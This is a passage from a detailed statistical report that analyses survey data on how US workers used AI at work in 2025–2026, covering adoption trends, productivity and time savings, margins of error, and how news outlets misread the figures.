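The share of AI users who use coding assistants rose from 14% in Gallup's 2025 results to 16% in 2026, even though the share within each group stayed the same. In both years, 22% of frequent users and 8% of less frequent users used them. Frequent users grew from a little under half of all AI users to 58%, which is enough to raise the total by one or two points. The questions were not identical, so the matching percentages may be partly luck, but the figures show no sign that the typical frequent user has taken up coding.

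### Which uses come with productivity gains?

The most common uses of AI have the lowest productivity ratings. Among people who use AI for coding or automation, 77% report a positive effect on their productivity, compared with 65% of those who use it for search or research. Reported productivity varies more with the number of uses. Of people who use AI for one or two purposes, 45% report a positive effect, compared with 66% of those with three or four, 78% with five or six, and 90% with seven or more.

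Kemp warns that the second pattern does not prove that adding uses increases the benefit. People who find AI valuable look for more ways to use it, and some jobs offer more opportunities than others. Jones found that AI users are more likely than non-users to already hold good-quality jobs. Someone with interesting work and a helpful employer may rate many things more highly, including AI.

The ratings for each type of use have the same selection problem. Someone who uses AI for seven purposes counts in seven ratings, while someone who uses it for one counts in one, so all the ratings overrepresent people who use AI for many purposes. The ratings for specialized uses are probably skewed the most.

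An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 of 100 AI users use it for a narrow set of tasks, and 45% of them report a gain. The other 50 use it for a broad set of tasks, and 78% of them report a gain. In the narrow group, 20 people write with AI but only two code with it. In the broad group, 33 write with it and 15 code with it.

Writing: (20 × 45% + 33 × 78%) ÷ 53 = 66%

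Coding: (2 × 45% + 15 × 78%) ÷ 17 = 74%

In this example, coding is rated eight points higher than writing, even though neither use affects anyone's productivity rating. The actual gap is nine points. The ratings alone are weak evidence that AI is more useful for coding than for writing, though it may well be, and an employer should not expect a writer's productivity to jump because she starts automating her calendar.

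### Better productivity, but the same way of working

In May 2026, 65% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency, according to Gallup. Only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organization. Gallup concludes that for most workers AI improves existing ways of working and does not lead to new ones.

The gap between 65% and 14% overstates the difference because the two figures use different thresholds. The 65% combines "somewhat positive" and "extremely positive" answers, while the 14% includes only people who chose the strongest level of agreement. Only 17% of employees called the effect on their productivity "extremely positive", three points more than the 14%. The questions also differ in scope. A nurse can judge whether AI saves her time on paperwork but may have little idea how it has changed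 the hospital's billing department.

Gallup also writes that "two in three employees" say AI has improved their productivity, without saying that this figure, 65%, covers only employees at organizations that have adopted AI. Those organizations employed 47% of workers in May, so about 31 in every 100 employees work at one and report an improvement. The share of the whole workforce that has benefited is probably higher, because people who use AI on their own at other organizations may benefit too.

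The February 2026 survey had almost the same results. Again 65% reported a positive effect, 16% called it extremely positive, and fewer than one in ten reported a negative one. Kemp found that among AI users, 21% of leaders and 13% of individual contributors reported an extremely positive effect. Health care workers and people in technical and professional roles also tended to report more positive effects. Workers in service and office support roles were more likely to report little effect or a negative one.

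In February, 27% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI said the past year had brought large or very large disruptive changes to their workplace, compared with 17% at other organizations. Employees at organizations with AI were also more likely to say their employer was expanding its workforce (34% against 28%) and to say it was reducing it (23% against 16%). Reports of expansion exceeded reports of reduction by a similar margin in both groups, 11 points at organizations with AI and 12 points at those without.

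The largest organizations were an exception. At employers with 10,000 or more people that had adopted AI, slightly more employees reported reductions (33%) than expansion (30%). At employers of that size without AI, 36% reported expansion and 23% reductions. The survey can't establish that AI caused the difference. Big technology companies and banks adopt AI early, and they may have been cutting staff for other reasons, such as overhiring a few years earlier.

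### How much time does AI save?

Frequent users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most report no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup, November 16, 2026).

Searching and writing are also the two most common uses of AI, so it makes sense that people notice the difference there. But the findings cover only frequent users, who were 32% of employees in August 2026. People who found AI slow or unhelpful are less likely to be in that group. Saving time on writing also doesn't necessarily shorten the workday, since a manager who drafts a report in half the time may spend the rest checking it or writing a second one.

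In a July 2026 survey, Epoch AI asked workers about individual tasks and found that AI often didn't save time. Workers reported that a task took less time in 37% of cases when AI helped with part of it, and in 53% when AI did most or all of it. In about one case in six, they reported that the task took longer than before. They may have spent more time fixing the output or chosen to do the task more thoroughly.

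Workers used 66% of the AI output unchanged or with minor edits, though only 6% entirely unchanged. They heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved. It also found that 20% of workers now use AI for at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. For those tasks, AI may be saving the coworker's time as well as the user's.

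Workers used generative AI during an estimated 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours, according to Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) data reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). The economists who run the survey ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count non-users as having saved no time. The unrounded estimate of time saved is 2.167%, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database.

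Hours assisted: 40 hours × 6.3% = 2.5 hours

Hours saved: 40 hours × 2.167% = 0.87 hours, or 52 minutes

A 40-hour week therefore includes about two and a half hours of work with AI, which saves about 52 minutes. That saving is an average over all workers, of whom 39.2% had used generative AI that week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If users and non-users work equally long weeks, the average user saved about two hours and 13 minutes.

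These estimates require people to imagine a week without AI, which is hard. Tanzi can probably judge how long it would take to read a set of documents, because he used to do it. Walinski would have had to ask a colleague or say he didn't know, so it is less clear what he should answer. The FRED Blog calls the measurements "inherently approximate".

The U.S. Census Bureau asked much the same question in March 2026. Of the people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said they needed more time because of it.

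These answers also give a rough estimate of the average time saved. About 38.5% of all workers had used AI in the previous week (70% of the 55% who had ever used it for one of the listed tasks). If each person saved the middle amount in their range, and those in the top group saved five hours, the average over all workers would be 43 minutes. If the top group saved eight hours on average, it would be 53 minutes. Both are close to the 52 minutes in the RPS.

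### Who saves the most time?

In Northeastern University's survey of 20,275 workers in the summer of 2026, Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. In total, 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and saved at least an hour a week. Another 12% used it that often but saved less than an hour or nothing.

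Even the smallest savings consistent with those answers produce a higher average than the RPS does. The 9% saved at least eight hours each, and the remaining 24% who saved time saved at least one:

(9% × 8 hours) + (24% × 1 hour) = 0.96 hours, or about 58 minutes per worker

The real average in the Northeastern survey must be higher, because many people will have saved more than the minimum. The difference from the Census Bureau's survey is even larger. Answers to the Bureau's survey imply that about 6% of all workers saved more than four hours a week, while Northeastern found 9% saving at least eight. It seems unlikely that workers learned to save that much more time in the few months between March and the summer. The Northeastern survey recruited people online without random sampling, so it may have reached too many AI enthusiasts.

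Exaggeration by the people who report the largest savings can greatly distort the total, because one person who claims to save ten hours adds as much as ten people who save one. Still, the Census Bureau's answers also suggest that a small group accounts for much of the time saved. By the calculation above, the 6% of workers who saved more than four hours accounted for 40% to 52% of it. The exact shares are uncertain, but very few workers save close to the average of 52 minutes, since most save nothing and a few save most of a day.

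People with more education and higher incomes are more likely to save time with AI. In the Northeastern survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. The shares were 54% in households earning $100,000 or more and 19% in those earning under $50,000. By industry, they ranged from 74% in information and technology to 20% in hospitality and services, with health care and social assistance at 26%. When Lazer and colleagues valued each saved hour by household income, the 10% of workers whose saved time was worth the most accounted for 68% of the total value.

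Among AI users, 83% of those with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. Employers may train the people whose work suits AI best, so training could account for only part of that difference.

Workers may not get to keep the time AI saves them. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Some of these employers may be demanding ones that push workers both to use AI and to produce more. But if the answers are accurate, many employers are filling the saved time with more work, which should eventually show up in their companies' results.

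### Why executives see so little

Most executives say AI has not yet made their companies more productive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those executives, 89% said AI had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years (91% in the United States). Nine in ten also said it had no effect on the number of employees.

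To average the answers, the researchers counted a small effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average gain was 0.29% over three years, and the American figure was about the same. In the RPS, time savings had already reached 2.0% of work hours by the last quarter of 2025. If workers had turned all of that time into extra sales, productivity would have risen roughly seven times as much as the executives reported.

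Kemp suggests that the gap exists because many organizations have not redesigned their workflows around AI. That is plausible for a company where one department works faster and then waits for another. But a simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that saved time doesn't automatically produce sales. When Hatzidakis writes to parents more quickly, her school has nothing more to sell. An accountant who finishes a report by Thursday instead of Friday helps the company only if she does something useful with the extra day.

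A gain of 1% or 2% is also hard for an executive to detect, because prices, demand and staffing can each move sales per employee by much more than that in three years. An executive who can't see a difference would naturally answer "no impact." Workers may overestimate the time they save, since few measure it.

Evidence from a second group of executives suggests that the definition of productivity matters. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at about the same time. On average, these executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed the company's revenue and its number of employees, then calculated the gain in productivity from those two answers:

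Implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

The estimate based on revenue was only 0.6%, which is much nearer to the small effects that Yotzov and colleagues found than the executives' direct estimate of 1.8%. The direct estimate is close to the 2% of hours that workers in the RPS say they save. Much of the apparent disagreement between workers and executives may therefore come from asking one group about time and the other about sales.

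It probably doesn't explain everything. Yotzov and colleagues also asked about 3,000 American employees their questions about sales per employee, and the employees reported a more positive effect over the past three years than the executives did. But the employees expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9% over the next three years, while American executives expected 2.3%.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging behind productivity. They note that executives reported a 1.8% productivity gain for 2025 and expect a revenue-based gain of about the same size for 2026. That pattern is consistent with companies first working faster or better and then selling more a year later, but also with executives being optimistic about next year. The averages for both years hide a wide spread, as they do for workers. At least half of the executives reported no productivity gain from AI in 2025, so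 the whole 1.8% came from half of the companies or fewer.

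## Was AI use at work levelling off at the end of 2025?

AI use at work kept growing at the end of 2025, although one of Gallup's three measures barely rose. Total use went from 45% in August 2025 to 46% in the fall, which Kemp called flat, while frequent use rose by three percentage points and daily use by two. Total use then rose to 53% in August 2026.

The table shows Gallup's whole series. The 2024 figures for total and frequent use come from Axios, and the last column is calculated from the others.

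| Survey | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users | Daily users as a share of total users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% | 19% |
| May 2024 | 27% | 12% | 4% | 15% |
| May 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 20% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 22% |
| Fall 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 26% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 26% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 30% |

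The first three surveys were a year apart, while the later ones were about three months apart. Total use grew by 13 points in the year to May 2025, or a little over three points per quarter, so one point of growth in a quarter was slow by comparison.

Growth had seemed to stall once before, between 2023 and 2024, and Den Houter took this as a sign that employees would need leadership and training before they used AI more. Daily use then doubled within a year. Total use had already grown by six points during the apparent stall, so the number of users rose first and frequent use followed. In the fall of 2025, by contrast, the number of users did not grow.

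### Signs of a plateau

Growth in total use slowed in the fall, right after a five-point rise over the summer. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, an article on the August survey, described all three of Gallup's measures as accelerating, but one quarter later this was no longer true of total use.

Growth in AI use seemed to be slowing in the technology industry too. Total use there rose only from 76% to 77%, and Kemp saw "signs of leveling" in the number of users. Technology has the highest share of AI users of any industry Gallup tracks, so it would probably run out of new users first. If total use there had stopped at 77%, other industries might well stop at lower levels, since more of their jobs involve work that a chatbot can't do.

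Kemp suggested that these differences between jobs might explain the overall slowdown. Gallup's results from May 2025 partly support this. Frequent use among production and front-line workers had gone from 11% to 9% in two years, which Gallup called essentially flat, while among white-collar workers it had risen by 12 points in one year, to 27%. If nearly all the growth comes from white-collar workers, it has to slow as fewer of them are left to start using AI.

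But the fall figures don't fit this explanation very well. Total use grew by four points in health care and three in manufacturing, more than in technology. Use could also still grow among office workers, because about a third of employees in remote-capable roles were not total users.

Whether AI use is levelling off also depends on how often people use it. An employee who goes from using a chatbot once a month to using it every day doesn't raise total use, because that figure already included her. In technology, frequent use rose from 50% to 57% in the same quarter that total use rose by one point.

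Frequent use was also growing at every rank, rising from 33% to 44% among leaders and from 16% to 23% among individual contributors between May and the fall of 2025. Flat total use might worry a company that sells AI tools by subscription, but one that charges by usage would have had little reason to worry.

### Could chance explain the changes?

Both surveys have a sampling error, so the change between them is less certain than either result alone. Kemp's table of survey methods gives the sample size and design effect (the factor by which weighting inflates the variance) for each quarter. August had 23,068 respondents and a design effect of 2.46, and the fall had 22,368 and 2.26. For the rise in daily use from 10% to 12%, the 95% margin of error is:

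1.96 × √(2.46 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 23,068 + 2.26 × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 22,368) = 0.0088, or about ±0.9 points

The same formula gives the margins for the other two measures.

| Measure | Change from August to fall 2025 | Margin of error for the change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total users | +1 point | ±1.4 | −0.4 to +2.4 |
| Frequent users | +3 points | ±1.2 | +1.8 to +4.2 |
| Daily users | +2 points | ±0.9 | +1.1 to +2.9 |

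The rises in daily and frequent use were therefore very probably real, but total use could have fallen slightly, stayed the same or risen by more than two points.

Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because a reported one-point rise could be a rise of 0.2 points (from 45.4% to 45.6%) or 1.8 points (from 44.6% to 46.4%). For daily use, the smallest rise that rounds to "10% to 12%" is one point, from 10.5% to 11.5%, still just above the margin of 0.9 points.

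The formula is also meant for two unrelated samples, but many members of Gallup's panel answer in more than one quarter. Someone who used AI in August most likely still used it in November, so some of the chance error is the same in both surveys and cancels out. If a third of the respondents were the same people and their two answers had a correlation of 0.7 (both numbers are invented), the margin for total use would shrink from 1.4 points to about 1.2.

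The margins of error would be larger if many respondents never saw the AI question. With only 10,000 answers per quarter, the lowest number that Makridis's description of the data suggests, they would be about 2.1 points for total use, 1.8 for frequent use and 1.3 for daily use. The reported rises in frequent and daily use would still exceed their margins, though the unrounded rise in daily use could be smaller than its margin.

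A constant error affects the trend less than it affects the 12% figure itself. If the Gallup Panel always contains a few too many people who like technology, every figure in the series is too high by a similar amount, so the changes between them are still roughly correct.

The evidence that growth slowed is stronger than the evidence that it stopped. Growth in total use fell from five percentage points in one quarter to one in the next. The margin of error for that four-point drop is about ±2.5 points, which is wide because any error in the August figure counts twice. If that figure was too high by chance, it would make growth look faster in the summer and slower in the fall. The drop is larger than the margin of error, although rounding alone could account for as much as two of the four points.

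Growth was probably slower in the fall than in the summer, but the two quarters together added six points, or three per quarter, which is almost the pace of the year before. Because the summer was unusually fast and the fall unusually slow, the data would show no slowdown without the August survey.

### Six points in finance, one point overall

Total use grew much more in several large industries than in the workforce as a whole, which is puzzling. The August figures come from Kemp and Axios. The fall figures are also Kemp's, except for the 40% for finance, which is from Makridis, and the health care figures, which are from Becker's Hospital Review.

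| Industry | Total users, August to fall | Change | Frequent users, August to fall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 58% to 64% | +6 | 33% to 40% | +7 |
| Professional services | 57% to 62% | +5 | 30% to 36% | +6 |
| Health care | 37% to 41% | +4 | 21% to 25% | +4 |
| Manufacturing | 38% to about 41% | +3 | 18% to – | – |
| Technology | 76% to 77% | +1 | 50% to 57% | +7 |
| Retail | 33% to 33% | 0 | 18% to 19% | +1 |
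| All employees | 45% to 46% | +1 | 23% to 26% | +3 |

The six industries gained about three points on average in total use, and none of them lost any. Suppose they employ half of all workers. They would then have added 1.5 points to total use:

50% × 3 points = 1.5 points

For the overall rise to be exactly one point, total use in the other half of the workforce would have to have fallen by one point. That would be odd while AI was spreading, but rounding could account for the apparent fall. A true overall rise of 1.5 points could easily appear as "45% to 46%", and in that case use in the other half would only need to have stayed flat.

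Some of the other half work in the four industries missing from the table: K-12 schools, colleges, government and social services. Others work in fields outside Gallup's ten industries, such as construction, trucking, hotels and restaurants, and it's plausible that AI use was flat among cooks and drivers.

The industry gains are also much less precise than the overall gain. If finance had 1,000 respondents in each quarter and a similar design effect, the margin of error for its change would be about ±6.5 points, so even the largest gain in the table could be due to chance. Health care is a bigger industry, but even with 2,500 respondents its margin would be about four points, the same as its reported gain.

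The figures for professional services show how much results from these small samples can vary. Frequent use there was 34% in May 2025, 30% in August and 36% in the fall. It seems unlikely that one in nine frequent users stopped using AI frequently by August and that even more people started by November. The dip in August probably made the fall increase look larger than it was.

The same caution applies to the seven-point jump in technology. Frequent use was 50% in both May and August, then jumped in a single quarter, and with 1,000 respondents the margin of error would be almost as large as the jump. Daily use later rose from 31% in the fall to 44% in August 2026, so technology workers probably were using AI more often, but the increase may not all have happened in those three months.

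Frequent use presents the same puzzle as total use. It rose four to seven points in four of the five industries with figures, but only three points overall. The industries missing from the table may have lagged, but frequent use adds less support for that explanation than an independent measure would, because both measures come from the same respondents. If the bankers Gallup reached in November were unusually keen on AI, both of finance's figures would be too high.

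A change in the mix of workers could also hold down the overall figure even if AI use grew in every industry. Gallup does not list industry among its weighting characteristics. If one in every 100 fall respondents had worked in retail instead of technology, total use would have been about 0.4 points lower, since use in the two industries differs by 44 points. A shift that large would be unusual in a sample of 22,000, so this probably explains only a small part of the discrepancy.

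### The same quarter in other surveys

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which asks only about generative AI, found rapid growth in the same three months. The share of workers using generative AI for their job rose from 37.4% in August 2025 to 40.7% in November, according to Bick and colleagues' data series. Allen noted that this was the fastest growth since the survey began tracking work use.

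| RPS survey | Workers using generative AI for their job | Change from the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 33.3% | – |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 31.0% | −2.3 |
| First quarter 2025 | 32.7% | +1.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 35.1% | +2.3 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 37.4% | +2.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 40.7% | +3.4 |
| First quarter 2026 | 43.4% | +2.7 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 45.2% | +1.8 |

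The RPS is much smaller than Gallup's survey. If about 4,000 of its respondents have jobs, the margin of error for a quarterly change would be about ±2.1 points in a random sample, and somewhat larger after weighting. The 3.4-point rise is probably real, but the survey is too small to show that growth was faster in the fall than in the summer. The 2.3-point drop in late 2024, just before six straight quarters of growth, may have been mostly noise.

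The two surveys' results are closer than "flat" and "fastest growth" suggest. Gallup's rise of 1 ± 1.4 points and the RPS rise of 3.4 ± 2.1 are both consistent with a true rise of about two points. That would mean AI use was still growing, though more slowly than Gallup measured over the previous year.

*How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks several surveys, reported in its November 2026 summary that work use was still rising towards 50% in Gallup's survey and the RPS but had fallen in the survey by Hartley and colleagues. Each round of that survey has about 4,200 respondents on average, so a drop of two points could be due to chance, as the RPS drop in late 2024 may have been. The drop is still a reason not to treat the growth as certain.

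The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) doesn't settle the question, even though it runs every two weeks and gets about 20,000 responses each time. This is because the Bureau widened its AI question in November 2025 to cover any business function, just as Gallup was finishing its fall survey.

Under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from a little under 6% to a little under 10%. Allen found that growth had slowed in the second quarter of 2025, well before Gallup's flat quarter, except in finance, where the share more than doubled over the year. Most of the jump to about 18% at the end of 2025 came from the new wording, so it doesn't show whether real growth continued or slowed that fall.

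The two series can't be joined well by multiplying all the old figures by the size of the jump, because the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Nobody knows, either, whether the uses the old question left out had been growing at the same rate as the ones it covered.

In the new series, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Small firms make up most of the total but employ a minority of workers, so the nearly flat total is compatible with the growth Gallup found among employees.

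The BTOS doesn't count how many people in a firm use AI, so it could not have shown whether workers' use was levelling off, even without the change in wording.

### After the fall

The apparent plateau ended in Gallup's next survey, in February 2026, when total use rose four points to 50%, well outside the margin of error. If use had grown steadily from August 2025 to February 2026, it would have been a little over 47% in early November, about a point above the figure Gallup reported. Chance and rounding could have made the fall figure slightly too low, which would explain both the slow quarter and the fast one after it. Growth may also have actually sped up, since the share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI rose from 38% in the fall to 47% in May.

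Over a longer period, the fall hardly stands out. Total use grew by six points both in the half-year before that survey, from May 2025, and in the half-year after it, to May 2026. Growth in frequent use, the measure that had looked strongest in January, slowed from seven points in the first half-year to four in the second. Among individual contributors, it slowed from seven to three. The overall three-point slowdown in frequent use is only a little more than chance would explain, and rounding could account for much of it.

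Total use rose by two points in May 2026 and by one in August, to 53%. Gallup's August figure is about as uncertain as the one from the previous fall, and the true change could be zero or more than two points. Total use grew by three points from February to August, compared with five in the six months before. The margin of error for that two-point difference is about 2.4 points, so the slowdown could be chance. But growth in the RPS also shrank, from 3.4 points to 2.7 and then 1.8, which makes a real slowdown in 2026 more plausible. A lack of potential new users would not explain it, since 47% of employees were still not counted as users.

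The mix of users changed more clearly than their number. The share of employees who use AI only occasionally, at most a few times a month, can be found by subtracting frequent users from total users. It was 21% in both May 2025 and August 2026, and stayed between 20% and 22% in the months between. Total and frequent use each grew by 13 points over those 15 months. New users may have started out using AI several times a week, but it is more likely that occasional users began using it more often and new occasional users replaced them.

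Between 2023 and 2024, the share of occasional users rose from 10% to 15%, while daily users fell from 19% of all users to 15%. The daily share then rose to 26% in the fall of 2025 and 30% in August 2026, double its 2024 level.

The RPS does not show that part of the trend. In Allen's figures, total, weekly and daily use all grew by about a third in the year to November 2025, so daily users made up 29% of all users at both the start and the end. Gallup has no survey from the fall of 2024 for an exact comparison, but its daily users rose from 20% to 26% of all users between May and the fall of 2025 alone. The two surveys may differ because the RPS, which uses an opt-in panel, started from a higher share.

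## How did news outlets read the survey, and did their readings hold up?

Citing Gallup's fall survey, some news outlets reported that American workers were adopting AI rapidly, others that adoption had stalled, and others that half the workforce never used it. Gallup's figures can support all three accounts, depending on which measure a reporter picks and how far back the comparison goes.

| Measure | Spring 2023 to fall 2025 | August to fall 2025 |
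|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 4% to 12% (3 times the earlier share) | 10% to 12% (1.2 times) |
| Frequent users | 11% to 26% (2.4 times) | 23% to 26% (1.13 times) |
| Total users | 21% to 46% (2.2 times) | 45% to 46% (1.02 times) |

### "A remarkable pace"

O'Brien and Sanders opened their AP story with the "remarkable pace" at which workers had adopted AI over the past few years, and compared the new figures with the 21% of 2023. In Gallup's own report, Kemp mostly compared the fall figures with the previous quarter's, so he described the change more modestly, writing that employees used AI "slightly more often" and that frequent use had "inched up".

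Both descriptions are accurate, but the AP story gives neither the previous quarter's figures nor the 49% who never used AI. It mentions a possible plateau only in the technology sector, where O'Brien and Sanders wrote that daily or regular use had grown significantly but that "AI adoption" might be starting to plateau. That is correct if "adoption" means the number of users, which was levelling off while frequent use jumped, but few readers would notice the distinction.

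The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*, a reworded version of the AP story, dropped the distinction. It said the "explosive increase" in regular use among technology employees might be starting to plateau, but regular use was the measure that had just risen by seven percentage points.

The Independent also called the 12% "significant" and wrote of a "rapid acceleration" in adoption. In survey reports, "significant" usually describes a difference too large to be due to chance. Here it seems to mean only "large", which is debatable when about seven in eight employees don't use AI daily. "Acceleration" is wrong for that autumn, because Kemp described growth in frequent use as on par with earlier quarters, and growth in total use had slowed.

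The technology site TechSpot reported the findings less precisely. Jacobs wrote in *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* that 25% of workers used AI frequently. Gallup's figure was 26%, which the AP had rounded to "roughly one-quarter". In the text, Jacobs wrote "nearly one in four", which suggests a figure below 25%. The tripling in the headline is true only of daily use, and it took about two and a half years. Jacobs also suggested that adoption "may have reached saturation" in some high-skilled sectors, a much stronger claim than the AP's "starting to plateau".

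The AP story added much to Gallup's report, which has no interviews and nothing about job losses. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed workers, included results from earlier Gallup surveys and quoted a researcher on which workers might struggle if AI took their jobs. They also noted that the AI industry and the US government are promoting AI at work, and that the industry needs more customers to justify its spending on computing.

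Editors then emphasized very different parts of the same text. Fortune's headline featured Gene Walinski, the 70-year-old Home Depot associate, and quoted him saying that his job would suffer without AI. He is unusual, since only 10% of retail employees used AI daily and about two-thirds of all daily users had jobs they could do from home. By contrast, North State Journal ran *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) with a subheading saying that AI was less common in service-based sectors.

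### "Flatlining"

TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* answered that "this major survey thinks so". Kemp had called total use "flat" in a single quarter and had written that overall adoption "appears to be slowing". TechRadar extended this to AI adoption in general, citing a rise in daily use of "just two percentage points". But going from 10% to 12% in one quarter is fast growth, and at that rate daily use would double within a year. Daily use did not flatline, though it grew more slowly than that, reaching 16% nine months later.

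A local news site's headline, *AI use deepens, but adoption stalls* (2026), was closer to Gallup's report because it separated how often people used AI from how many used it. The article said the share of total users, which had risen one point in the survey, "didn't budge". Tom Jones wrote on the finance and technology site Sherwood that daily, frequent and total use had all increased. The margin of error for the one-point change was about ±1.4 points, so the survey could not show which article was right.

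TechRadar also noted that 32% of employees whose jobs can't be done remotely used AI, and judged these jobs to be "around two years behind" desk jobs. That is a reasonable description of the past, because use in remote-capable roles was 28% in spring 2023, but it would be too optimistic as a forecast. Use in jobs that can't be done remotely had risen by 17 points in two and a half years, and at that pace it would take another five years to reach the 66% reported for remote-capable roles.

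TechRadar compared Gallup's results with a study by Hitachi Vantara, a company that sells data storage and related systems, to show a "clear divide between deployment and actual usage". In that study, 98% of organizations were "using, piloting or exploring AI". According to DQ Channels, the company had surveyed 1,244 business and IT leaders in 15 countries. The 98% is therefore a share of organizations in many countries, including any that were only exploring AI, while Gallup's figures are shares of individual US employees.

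The figure is much lower under a stricter threshold. DQ Channels reports that 69% of organizations in the survey had widely adopted AI or made it critical to their operations. TechRadar also says, without giving a source, that 95% of organizations get no return on their generative AI investments because of gaps in their infrastructure.

Less than three months after TechRadar reported that AI use was flatlining, it published *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*. Gallup had reported in April 2026 that total use reached 50% in its February survey. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* said that there was "no stopping the growth" and that frequent use was at an all-time high, but this had been true of frequent use in every survey since Gallup's first, in 2023. A four-point rise in one quarter does not show that growth is unstoppable, just as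 the earlier one-point rise did not show that it was over.

### "Up 21%"

TechRadar's April article contains a more basic mistake. It says the share of employees using AI was "up 21%" from three years earlier, but 21% was the share in 2023. It had since risen to 50%, an increase of 29 percentage points, or 138%. A reader who took "up 21%" literally would conclude that about 41% of employees had used AI in 2023 (50 ÷ 1.21), or 29% if the writer meant percentage points. Both figures make AI use appear to have grown much more slowly than it did.

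The article also calls the increase from 46% to 50% "a rise of 4%", but it was a rise of four percentage points, or nearly 9%. This mistake is common and does less harm, because most readers will guess what the writer meant.

TechRadar also wrote that many workers were "softening their stance" on AI. Kemp reported that more workers used AI and that more expected to lose their job to technology, but he gave no data on whether they liked AI more. People may use a tool more because they like it, because their manager expects it, or because their software now includes it.

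Axios wrote that "half of Americans" now used AI at work, but Gallup had surveyed only employees, which excludes children, retirees and people without jobs. If there are 150 million employees, half of them would be 75 million people, less than a quarter of the US population.

### "Half of workers never use AI"

The headline of Allwork.Space's *Half Of Workers Never Use AI, According To New Gallup Report* (2026) rounds 49% up to half and is otherwise correct. The article also reports the rise in daily use and says that total adoption "appears to be plateauing" while frequent use deepens.

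Sherwood and Jones treated the 49% quite differently. Jones's headline gave the 12%, and most of the text was about growth. Only the last paragraph mentioned the 49% who never used AI, which Jones took as a sign that the boom hadn't reached some professions at all. That may be nearly true of truck drivers while they are driving, but it doesn't explain the whole 49%. Roughly a quarter of the employees who rarely or never used AI had jobs they could do remotely, and even in retail, the industry with the lowest use, a third of employees used AI.

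The answer "never" describes what people did at the time of the survey, though it is also easy to misread as a settled decision not to use AI. Many of those people have since started using it.

### An August survey in January

On January 28, three days after Gallup published its fall results, AI News (2026) described a Gallup survey as "covering the period to the end of December 2025", but its next sentence dated the interviews to August. The article's figures (more than 23,000 respondents, with about 45% using AI at all and 10% using it daily) match the survey that Kemp dated to August 5–19. The fall survey ended on November 13, so neither survey ran to the end of December.

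Semafor's *More Americans using AI at work, poll finds* (2025) had already covered the August results on December 15. Anyone who read both the AP and AI News that week could have concluded that daily use had fallen from 12% in November to 10% at the end of the year. AI News also reported use in finance and professional services as just under 60%, but the fall figures were 64% and 62%.

The article also treated Gallup's overlapping groups as separate. It reported that around 45% of workers used AI "a few times a year" but only about 10% used it every day, although the 45% includes the daily users.

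### Who are the 6.1 million vulnerable workers?

The AP's passage on jobs relied on Sam Manning, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Manning told the AP that most of the workers whose jobs AI is most likely to disrupt are "pretty adaptable", because they tend to have more education, broader skills and more savings. But his research also found 6.1 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and less able to adapt.

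The number comes from *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), which covers 356 occupations that make up 95.9% of the US workforce. The paper measures exposure with one of the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which counts a task fully if a language model alone could speed it up substantially, and as half if the model would need additional software.

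They then estimated each occupation's "adaptive capacity", meaning how well its workers could cope with losing their jobs. It has four parts:

- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt such as credit card balances.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations, especially large and growing ones.
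- **Local job market:** how densely jobs cluster in the places where these workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score because older workers usually find it harder to get a new job.

For transferable skills, Manning and Aguirre compared each occupation *i* with every other occupation *j*:

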